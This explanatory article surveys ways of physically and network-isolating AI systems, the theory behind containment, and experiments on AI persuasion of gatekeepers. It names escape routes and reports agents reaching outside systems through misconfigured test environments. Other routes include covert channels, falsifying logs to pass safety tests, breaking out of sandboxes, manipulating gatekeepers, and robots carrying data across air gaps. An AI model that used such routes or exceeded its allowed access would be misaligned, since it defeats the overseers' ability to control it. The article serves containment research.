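# Physically isolated and air-gapped AI systems, including humanoid robots: what isolation costs and whether it holds

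## What it means to isolate an AI system

Isolating an AI system means deliberately limiting its inputs, its outputs and the networks it can reach. Researchers also call this boxing, confinement or containment, terms that Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat as synonyms in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. The aim is to reduce the damage that a system can do when nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Isolation also makes the system less useful, because most of a modern AI system's value depends on those same inputs, outputs and network connections.

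Suppose a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, runs on a single server in a locked room. The server has no network cable, and a technician has removed its wireless card. One person types questions at a keyboard and reads the answers on a screen.

The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy. During training, a program runs the model on large amounts of text, and later on scored tasks, and adjusts the weights to improve the results. After training, someone carried the finished file into the room on a drive.

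By itself, such a model only produces text. Developers extend it with tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a command, such as a search engine, a web browser or an interpreter that runs code. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, using the result of each action to choose the next. In the locked room, an agent could still run code on the server, but it could not look anything up online or send anything out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives its models browsers and code environments while it is still training them, so isolation matters during training too.

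Even an AI system in a locked room has channels, which are paths by which information or physical effects enter or leave the system, whether or not anyone intended them. The keyboard, the screen and the drive that brought in the weights are all channels, and so is the person using the system, who remembers what she read after she goes home. Babcock and colleagues describe less obvious channels. A system could adjust its computation so that the server's power use forms a signal, or it could hide a message inside an image.

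### What a developer can restrict

A developer can restrict inputs, outputs and network access, and can tighten each without touching the others.

Inputs include sensors such as cameras and microphones, the messages users type, and the training data. The developer controls everything the system learns from, an advantage that ordinary computer security lacks. Babcock and colleagues suggest withholding personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the system's own hardware and software. A stronger version confines the system to a virtual environment with few clues about the world outside, which is arguably how the AI company DeepMind trained its Atari-playing program. But Babcock and colleagues also point out that teaching a system what people value requires information about people, which also helps with manipulating them. Experts disagree about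 how little data is safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from a tiny sample, while Dileep George, who helped found the AI startup Vicarious, thinks knowledge comes only from long and gradual observation.

Outputs include text, images, speech, code that someone else will run, and physical movement. A developer can restrict the output, for instance to yes-or-no answers, or control who receives it. A gatekeeper is a person who reads an isolated system's output or decides what it may connect to.

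Network access deserves separate treatment because it is both an input and an output. A web search brings information in, but every query also sends a message to someone else's computer. A network link also works at machine speed and connects the system to people and machines that no gatekeeper chose.

### A ladder of isolation

The table lists five arrangements from loosest to tightest. The last column uses Babcock and colleagues' light, medium and heavy levels, which are explained in the discussion of cost below.

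| Arrangement | What separates the system from the world | Channels that stay open | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Operating-system rules on which files, programs and addresses a program may use | Whatever the rules permit, often including some network addresses; flaws in the operating system underneath | Light |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own operating system | The simulated disk, display and network card; the shared physical processor and graphics chip | Light |
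| Cluster with managed outside links | Rules and equipment that block traffic to outside networks, with exceptions | The exceptions, such as links for monitoring; traffic between machines inside the cluster | Light to medium |
| Air-gapped site with removable media | No wired or wireless link to any outside network | Drives that staff carry in and out; screens and keyboards; the staff; radio emissions and power use | Medium to heavy |
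| Air-gapped site with restricted human-readable output | As above, and no drive leaves | What the gatekeeper reads; drives that staff carry in; radio emissions and power use | Heavy |

A sandbox is a software environment that restricts what a program can reach on a machine that may itself be connected to a network. ChatGPT runs its users' code in one. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that it blocks general internet access from that code, so the sandbox is offline for most purposes. It still has two managed links. The code can install software packages through internal relays that OpenAI curates, and a separate function can download files from selected public addresses.

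A virtual machine runs a program on a simulated computer, so a program that breaks the rules of its operating system still controls only the simulation. But the simulation has bugs, like other software. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they checked had critical vulnerabilities reported within the previous two years. They propose combining different kinds of mechanisms so that one flaw does not compromise the whole container.

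Frontier models, the most capable of their day, need many machines working together, so the third step is to isolate the whole cluster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a setup in which sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate the workload from the computer it runs on, and network perimeters cut the cluster off from the internet. Inside the perimeter, the company keeps a stored copy of web content that stands in for the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this copy an offline world.

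An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless link between a computer or network and outside networks. The standard definition, which the Estonian security glossary AKIT reprints in *air gap (2)*, adds that data may cross only by hand, under human control. An air-gapped site can therefore exchange a great deal of data with the world, as long as somebody carries it. Some sites replace part of the carrying with a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. This arrangement is network isolation rather than an air gap, since even a tightly managed monitoring link lets data cross without being carried by hand.

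The locked room counts as the highest level of isolation, but it is one of the less strict setups at that level because free text on a screen leaves plenty of room for persuasion or a hidden message. In the strictest setup, the system answers only a few yes/no questions, and a separate mechanism shuffles the answers before anyone sees them.

An air gap does not make the lower steps redundant. As Babcock and colleagues point out, it does not protect the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware from the system inside. If a model on a disconnected server can edit its own log files, it could appear to pass a safety test that it failed, and its developers would then connect it to the internet themselves. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three computer scientists, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, therefore sets requirements for a container that go well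 beyond disconnection. The container should keep logs truthful, allow tests to be repeated exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and prevent separate tests from communicating.

### Why a humanoid robot is a special case

The ladder is based on the assumption that a system affects the world only through data. A humanoid robot takes input through cameras and microphones and usually has a wireless link, all of which a developer can handle much as they would on a server. But a robot with an on-board model, one that runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network, can still walk, lift and talk after the developer removes the link, so its body remains an output channel.

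The first requirement in Babcock and colleagues' 2016 list is that developers should understand exactly what their system interacts with and prevent all other interactions. This is already a hard engineering problem on a server, and a robot in a kitchen interacts with whatever and whoever happens to be there. Narrowing the output, which defines the top step of the ladder, would also defeat most of the purpose of building a robot, since one that may only answer yes or no can't do physical work. Developers can limit a robot's force and speed or fence off its workspace, as factories have long done with fixed robot arms, but people want humanoids mainly for places without fences.

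The body can also undo the other restrictions. A machine with working hands can in principle plug in a cable or carry a drive across a room, which is the kind of manual transfer that an air gap relies on people to control. The 2017 paper warns that actions which release a system may look harmless to people who do not understand the significance of "plugging things in". That warning is about human helpers, but a humanoid might not need one.

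### Containment levels and capability cost

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues sorted containment mechanisms by how much they burden the developer. Light containment is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development. Heavy containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness.

The 2017 paper keeps the names "light", "medium" and "heavy" and adds examples. Firewalls, sandboxes and ordinary virtual machines are light measures. Medium measures keep costs within the same order of magnitude, and include specialized hardware, live outside supervision that staff test with drills, and a slower kind of virtual machine that simulates every processor instruction. Heavy measures include the shuffled yes/no answers, running the whole system as an encrypted computation, and putting the data centre somewhere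 very hard to get to. The paper also redefines "heavy" as containment that deserves confidence even against a superintelligent system, which could use any theoretically possible exploit.

"Heavy" can therefore mean either a large burden on developers or a high degree of assurance, and a measure can have one without the other. This makes the air gap hard to classify. The 2017 paper lists it as a mechanism without giving it a level. According to the 2016 paper, it places a significant burden on developers and does little for most of a container's other requirements. An air gap does not provide enough assurance on its own to count as heavy, but its burden is medium for a small team with one server and heavy for a company with thousands of researchers. The levels in the table are based on burden.

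Making a container more secure can make it harder to use, and an unusable container also tends to become insecure. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers will tolerate a container's limitations up to a point, and then somebody will break a critical part of it to get around one. They expect this where the container does not work with researchers' usual tools or is too irritating to set up. They also expect competition to discourage heavy containment, because a team that adopts it in a race falls behind. They therefore predict that responsible developers will accept medium measures at most, and that developers who think they are far from a breakthrough will accept only light ones. If they are right, the strongest containment is the least likely to be in use when it matters. They based this forecast on incentives and had no data to support it at the time.

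Comparing isolation measures requires a clearer notion of price. Capability cost is the loss that isolation causes in any of four things.

- **Task success** is the share of tasks the system completes. The clean way to measure the loss is to give the same model the same tasks with and without the restriction. If it completes 80 of 100 with web access and 60 without (invented numbers), isolation costs 20 percentage points.
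- **Speed** covers slower computation and slower people. Simulating every processor instruction takes heavy computing overhead, and a gatekeeper who must read each answer before it leaves adds minutes or hours.
- **Currency of knowledge** is how up to date the system's information is. The model in the locked room knows nothing that happened after its training data ends, unless somebody carries in newer documents.
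- **Money** covers equipment, engineering and staff. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A full air gap would cost more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever they stand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

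A developer can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another. For example, OpenAI spends money on copying and indexing web pages for its offline world so that its models can still practise browsing. However, the copy grows more out of date until someone refreshes it.

### Whom isolation has to stop

Isolation may have to guard against the AI system itself, an outside attacker, or the developer or operator who controls the system. A measure that works against one of them can be nearly useless against another.

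An AI system can be a problem without being hostile to people. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable program whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already exploited bugs in the game to run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its score field can hold. A capable program could find the same trick. If the software around the game stores scores in a larger field, the program could score even higher by breaking out of the game into that software. It would then be running commands on a server, having raised its score each time it left a restricted environment.

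An outside attacker wants to steal the system's weights or give it orders. According to the 2017 paper, a laboratory with a working prototype of artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, is likely to attract espionage. An air gap works best against such attackers, because it forces them to come in person or find someone who will carry something across the gap.

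An air gap gives little protection against the developer, who controls the site and can reconnect the system. Babcock and colleagues (2016) consider an employee who deliberately releases a system for ideological reasons. They also describe a more ordinary route, in which developers unintentionally create a connection while working around a technical problem. A narrow output channel does not help in either case, because it limits only what the system can send to its gatekeeper. An employee could still copy the weights to a drive and take them off site.

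These parties can also combine unintentionally. In three of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached systems outside their tests, a setup mistake in an outside firm's test environment left internet access open and Anthropic's models used it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

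## Theoretical results on what isolation can guarantee

Computer scientists studied isolation long before capable AI systems existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) defines the problem as how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it sends none of the data back to the program's owner. Programmers already knew fairly well how to stop a program from reading or changing files it should not touch, but a program doing legitimate work can also send signals through the side effects of that work, which was harder to prevent.

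### Why useful programs leak

Suppose a company rents a payroll program and runs it on a shared computer. The program has to read the salaries and use memory, disk space and processor time. Lampson listed ways such a program could leak data. It could save the salaries in a file for the program's owner to collect, or send a message to another program. It could encode a few digits in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in speed.

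Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the confined program writes something that another program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are designed to carry information to an outsider. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, carry information but were not designed to.

Covert channels are hard to remove because every computation takes time and uses hardware, and how much it takes often depends on the data. Lampson pointed out that if a program has any effect on the system, however small, the right encoding can make a noisy signal reliable, though it may be very slow.

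Total isolation would stop a confined program from leaking data, but the program could not call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed instead that the customer fix everything an outsider could observe, including the size of the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system would then slow the program down or add fake disk activity to match. Since this could be demanding, he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate some leakage, limiting how much information a covert channel could carry.

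According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. To stop timing leaks, each program would need an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity, and it was unclear whether this could work when users can also tell time without the computer.

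Most of this carries over to AI. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between runs, because otherwise it could store data until its owner called it. A chat model meets this requirement if its operator wipes every conversation, but an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next does not. A covert channel also needs a receiver who knows what to look for. Unlike Lampson's program, a model on an air-gapped server may have no such receiver outside, which favours the developer. On a shared cluster, though, another copy of the same model could be the receiver.

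Lampson also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He worked from a list of the leaks he could think of. A guarantee about an isolated AI system likewise covers only the channels its designers have identified.

### Systems that only answer questions

Lampson wanted to protect the customer's data, so the program's answer to the customer was not a threat. With a very capable AI system, the answer may be the most dangerous channel. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "oracle", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

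In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box, meaning that the system can affect the world only through its answers. The system could still use those answers to trick, bribe or blackmail the people reading them, a risk that the experiments in the next section test on human volunteers. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer leads to the system's release, and that release earns it the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward will then give that answer. The designer can respond by removing either the answer or the reward.

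A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers written by its designer, which may be as short as "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

Limiting a system to a fixed list of answers can greatly narrow the channel. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Ten such choices distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so a system that picks one of 1,024 fixed answers releases 10 bits. English is so predictable that a common rule of thumb puts its content at about 1 bit per character, so a written reply of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, releases about 3,000 bits, 300 times as many. This figure assumes that the reply has to read like ordinary English. If the gatekeeper accepts any string of the 95 standard printable characters, each character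 can carry about 6.6 bits and the whole reply nearly 20,000.

Ten bits are too few for a persuasive argument, a working program or any useful part of the model's weights. A team can also read all 1,024 possible answers before the system runs, which is impossible for the 2³⁰⁰⁰ or so replies that the longer format allows.

But the number of bits measures only how many alternatives the system chooses among, not how much depends on the choice. If a hospital asks whether a drug is safe and acts on the reply, one wrong bit can kill people. The count also covers only the intended channel, so a system that controls when its answer appears may release more information through the delay. Bits also add up across questions, so answers to 300 questions at 10 bits each release as much as the page of English.

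Armstrong and O'Rourke required that the system's reward depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing from spreading a dangerous message over many questions. They also warned against splitting a question between systems. Suppose a designer trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. Two systems could supply 5 bits each, with each choosing among 32 safe messages. But some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous, and both systems would profit from a release. Splitting is safe only if the designer can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

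A narrow channel can still be useful. For example, the system could pick the most promising research project from a long list. To score the choice, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding both the chosen project and a random one, then rewarding the system based on the difference in their results.

Predictions cause more trouble because making one can cause it to come true. If a trusted system predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), more freedom in phrasing makes this worse, since an oracle can choose the wording most likely to fulfil its prediction.

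### Restricting what goes in

Babcock and colleagues advise keeping a system ignorant of the people overseeing it, which makes it harder for the system to manipulate them. A system that also knows little about its own situation will have more trouble planning around its container or recognising a test. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) treats a malicious model's ability to study its own sandbox as a critical line of attack, and describes hardware designed partly to prevent such study.

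Restricting inputs also helps protect against outsiders. An agent that reads web pages or emails may follow instructions an attacker has planted in them, and an air gap keeps most such text out. This is the most reliable argument for restricting inputs because the benefit doesn't depend on how intelligent or hostile the system is.

The case for keeping a system ignorant is weaker, because a language model already holds a great deal of knowledge before it is isolated. Its training text probably included psychology, operating-system manuals and published research on containment. Disconnecting the server withholds only what is new or local, such as the names of current staff, software flaws found since training, and the details of this particular container. The system's work can reveal some of that too. A programming task, for example, shows what software its developers use, and often the date.

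A developer could filter the training data instead, with the loss of capability described earlier, but the system may still learn of the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that a sufficiently advanced system would infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly. Their design lets the system learn about the world but is meant to make that knowledge useless for escape.

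### Removing the reason to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke had already proposed a simpler design of this kind, the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the computer shuts the system down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the computer hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer later rewards the system for how accurately it predicted what happened. The system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same idea in a causal diagram, in which the state of the real world no longer influences the system's reward.

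The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design also needs a scorer that the system cannot manipulate, and it works only for questions that an automatic process can eventually score.

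Cohen and colleagues applied the idea to a more general system, which can hold a conversation and work on any task its operator sets. They called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, where "myopic" means that it plans only for the current session.

1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer and closes the only door. The computer has no outside connection.
2. The system prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of turns, which together form an episode.
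3. The operator can press a button to leave early. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of zero for every remaining turn.
4. The operator leaves and may use the answers outside. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, and the door locks again.
5. When the system chooses what to print, it counts only the rewards of the current episode.

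All the rewards that the system counts are fixed before its answers can affect the outside world, so a plan to gain power outside would not increase them. Without the room, a reward-maximising system would have an incentive to gain power, because control over its surroundings would let it set its own rewards. The walls restrict the system's access to the world while the operator is inside. The operator then leaves knowing the answers, and safety depends on the system having had no reason to misuse those answers.

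The operator is there to judge the work, which an automatic scorer could do for simple tasks. Cohen and colleagues did not count the operator's presence as a safety measure. Their design has an advantage over those with an ordinary gatekeeper, because a system that persuades the operator to open the door only cuts off its own rewards.

However, the system has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could get this wrong. The computer stores rewards as numbers in its memory. The system might come to believe that the stored number is what counts, and that it could raise the number by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later tampers with the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits past experience as well as the correct one does.

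Cohen and colleagues' system considers many possible models of the world and acts on the most probable one. They tried to influence which model that is through each model's starting weight, which is proportional to βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1 and n is the amount of memory the model needs for its calculations during an episode. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 more memory cells than another starts out about a million times less probable. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. The penalty therefore favours models in which the outside world does not change until the door opens.

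They then proved, under several assumptions, that as β approaches zero, the probability that the system always plans with a harmless model from some episode onwards approaches 1. In a harmless model, no reward depends on anything the system's actions cause outside during that episode.

- **The room is sealed.** No information leaves while the door is closed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, describes a room opaque to all known ways that information can travel, which leaves Lampson's problem of unknown channels unsolved.
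- **The computer is intact.** Nobody has tampered with the machine that runs the algorithm.
- **The truth is among the options.** The set of world models that the system considers includes a perfectly accurate one. The set therefore has to be enormous, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice.
- **Harmful models need more memory.** Every sufficiently accurate model that would make outside interference worthwhile uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

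The guarantee also doesn't specify when the system will become harmless, only that it eventually will. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the system to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

The guarantee does not ensure good answers either. The system gains from convincing the operator, so correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. The system could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That may be true, but it depends on the operator's judgement under pressure, which the rest of the design avoids relying on.

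The largest gap is between the theorem's algorithm and real AI systems. The algorithm maximises the reward of one episode because its designers wrote it that way. Developers of current models use rewards to adjust billions of weights. The theorem does not show that the resulting model pursues only the reward of the current episode, so a laboratory could build the room today without getting the guarantee.

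### The halting-problem argument

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle because of a limit on what any computer can calculate. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

The argument rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this for every program. The usual proof assumes that a perfect checker exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker's prediction about this program is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

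Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and input and correctly reports whether running them will harm people. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful. Running T on I is itself harmless, so the new program harms people exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

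They applied this to a superintelligent system by assuming it can run any program and takes the whole state of the world as input. The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests.

The theorem concerns a single checker that must handle every possible program. According to *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the halting result leaves room for an algorithm that answers correctly for some inputs. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops will clearly halt. It may be very hard to establish whether a particular AI system in a particular container is safe, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible.

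Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment. They call a system containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A rule that refuses everything it cannot prove safe would never let a harmful program through, provided that its proofs are sound, but it would refuse some harmless ones. The theorem shows that no rule can avoid both kinds of error for all programs. Being certain that isolation prevents harm therefore means giving up some capability.

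Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Computer scientists can prove that some programs are correct, such as those for train scheduling, but only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. A superintelligent system that helped with epidemics or poverty would go far beyond those restrictions, so a cautious rule might refuse almost every useful request. This is a serious practical worry and probably applies to today's large models too, but it depends on the limits of current proof methods, which could improve, and does not follow from the halting problem.

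Real computers also have finite memory, unlike Turing's idealised machine, which has an endless tape. A machine with finite memory and no further input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle someone could always find out which it will do. This is of little practical help, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

The most important limitation for physical isolation is that Alfonseca and colleagues assume in their proof that a completely isolated computation is safe. They treat the first step of their constructed program as harmless because a Turing machine has no contact with the external world. Elsewhere they describe sealing a system in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and object that this would give up the system's benefits. Their theorem rules out an algorithm that can always determine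 whether a program will cause harm, but it leaves open how well a barrier works if it doesn't depend on that determination.

### From theory to a working container

A developer can avoid part of the problem by proving properties of the container, which can be small and simple, instead of the reasoning of a model with billions of weights. Mickens and colleagues took this approach in Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor (a program that runs and supervises virtual machines) for dangerous AI systems. They want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor is correct, which researchers have already achieved for other small hypervisors.

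Guillotine has four layers. In the hardware layer, the model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores with separate memory. On ordinary processors, a supervised program can share caches and other components with its supervisor, and these shared components can leak information in much the way Lampson described. Physical separation removes many of the channels for such leaks. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect its memory, switch it off, and stop it from adding new code to itself while it runs.

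In the software layer, the model must request every use of a network, disk or graphics chip through the hypervisor. The hypervisor examines each request, carries it out if it is acceptable and keeps a log. When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it identifies itself as running a potentially dangerous model. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to prevent models from improving each other.

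The third layer consists of physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants. There are six levels of isolation.

| Level | What the model can do | What happens to the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Send and receive data through monitored connections | Runs normally |
| Probation | The same, with tighter limits or more logging | Runs normally |
| Severed | Nothing outside its own cores | Stays on so that staff can examine the model |
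| Offline | Nothing | Loses power; switches disconnect the cables, reversibly |
| Decapitation | Nothing | As offline, but with damaged cables that staff must replace |
| Immolation | Nothing | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys it |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three of them can tighten isolation, but relaxing it takes five. A model that had won over four administrators could therefore neither relax its isolation nor stop the other three from tightening it. The control console and the hypervisor exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

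The fourth layer is law. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require Guillotine-style containers for models that pose systemic risks, with in-person inspections of the hardware and reduced legal liability for companies that comply. Without such laws, the voting rule gives little protection against a developer who appoints all seven administrators.

Guillotine is only a design, and Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative because the systems it targets did not exist when they wrote. They expect it to make models more expensive to run but do not estimate by how much. It is meant for models that have finished training, so it does not cover an agent that misuses its tools during training. Guillotine relies on a separate detector to decide when a model is misbehaving, and Mickens and colleagues treat that detector as a black box. They sketch several possible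 detectors, but by the halting-problem argument, none can be right about every program. At the standard level, the model's answers still reach people.

Since no container comes with a complete proof, developers need another way to show that an isolated system is safe enough. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted one from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, for example with a probability below 0.1%. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as that the model's weights will not leave the server, and supports each with evidence.

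Isolation supports what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The developer grants that an unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe, then argues that it cannot do so under the existing restrictions. To test this, a red team playing the attacker looks for the best ways around the restrictions and tries to show that neither users nor the system could carry them out. The developer must also justify assumptions about people, such as that the weights are secure from human thieves.

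Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen arguments on practicality, maximum strength and scalability, which is how well an argument holds up for very powerful systems. None gets the highest rating on all three. The top group overall includes monitoring, methods that make a system reason in readable text, and methods that test it in realistic trial environments, but not isolation.

On these criteria, isolation is practical, since a developer can disconnect a server today. It can also be strong while the system is weak enough for a red team to find every channel the system could find. It scales poorly, because the red team has to match the system at discovering channels, and a more capable system may discover some that no person has thought of. The value of isolation also depends on people using the system's answers, which become more useful but harder to check as the system becomes more capable.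 Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on control arguments for a time and then increasingly on evidence that the systems behave well.

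## Experiments on people who read an isolated system's output

An AI system disconnected from every network can still affect the outside world through its gatekeeper, the person who reads its output. For years, the best-known evidence on how well gatekeepers resist persuasion came from a game played over text chat. Researchers have since run controlled trials in which real AI models try to persuade thousands of people.

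### The AI-box games

In 2002, Yudkowsky thought that an AI far more capable than a person would talk its gatekeeper into releasing it, even from a sealed computer with a single text channel. He was arguing with people who believed such a computer could hold any AI, so he offered to play the AI himself in a private chat of at least two hours and to pay the gatekeeper if he failed. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

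Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. Under it, the person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The release must be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but can resist by any means, including simply refusing to release the AI. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

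Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of five games overall.

Other players have had less success as the AI. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning two games in 2013, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also reported one loss earlier that year and two more later, and described wins for the AI as rare exceptions among the many games played. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

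Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Few games have been played, and all the players volunteered. Gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to report it, as one such winner pointed out in reply to Datawitch. Without transcripts, nobody can check whether a gatekeeper yielded to an argument or to a wish to publicise the dangers of AI. Every gatekeeper also knew that the "AI" was a person and that letting it out would not be dangerous.

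The games may overstate or understate the risk. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation or ask a colleague, both of which the rules forbid. But a real system could spend months trying to persuade its gatekeepers, and it would not need a formal release. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine or allows a limited internet connection that can carry messages out. If the players reported honestly, the games show that some people who were sure they could not be persuaded were wrong, but not how common such people are.

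### Persuasion trials with real models

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which they randomly assigned people to real models. The experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The partner was either an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a human persuader competing for cash prizes. These persuaders included members of the public, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

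In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters did worse than the models, even after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI did.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay between messages | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
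|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI is the most relevant case for isolation, because a developer could impose the same limits on a boxed system. The limits reduced the AI to the level of a coached champion debater, but it kept roughly 70% of its persuasive effect. A 55-word message carries only about 330 bits, by the rule of thumb of 1 bit per character, so an AI can still persuade people through a fairly narrow channel.

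Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it gives. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion, while whether the claims were true mattered much less. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, so a gatekeeper who relies on sensing lies would have little protection.

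In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, which is more than three times the canvassers' effect. This is evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey, although no one could give more than £1.

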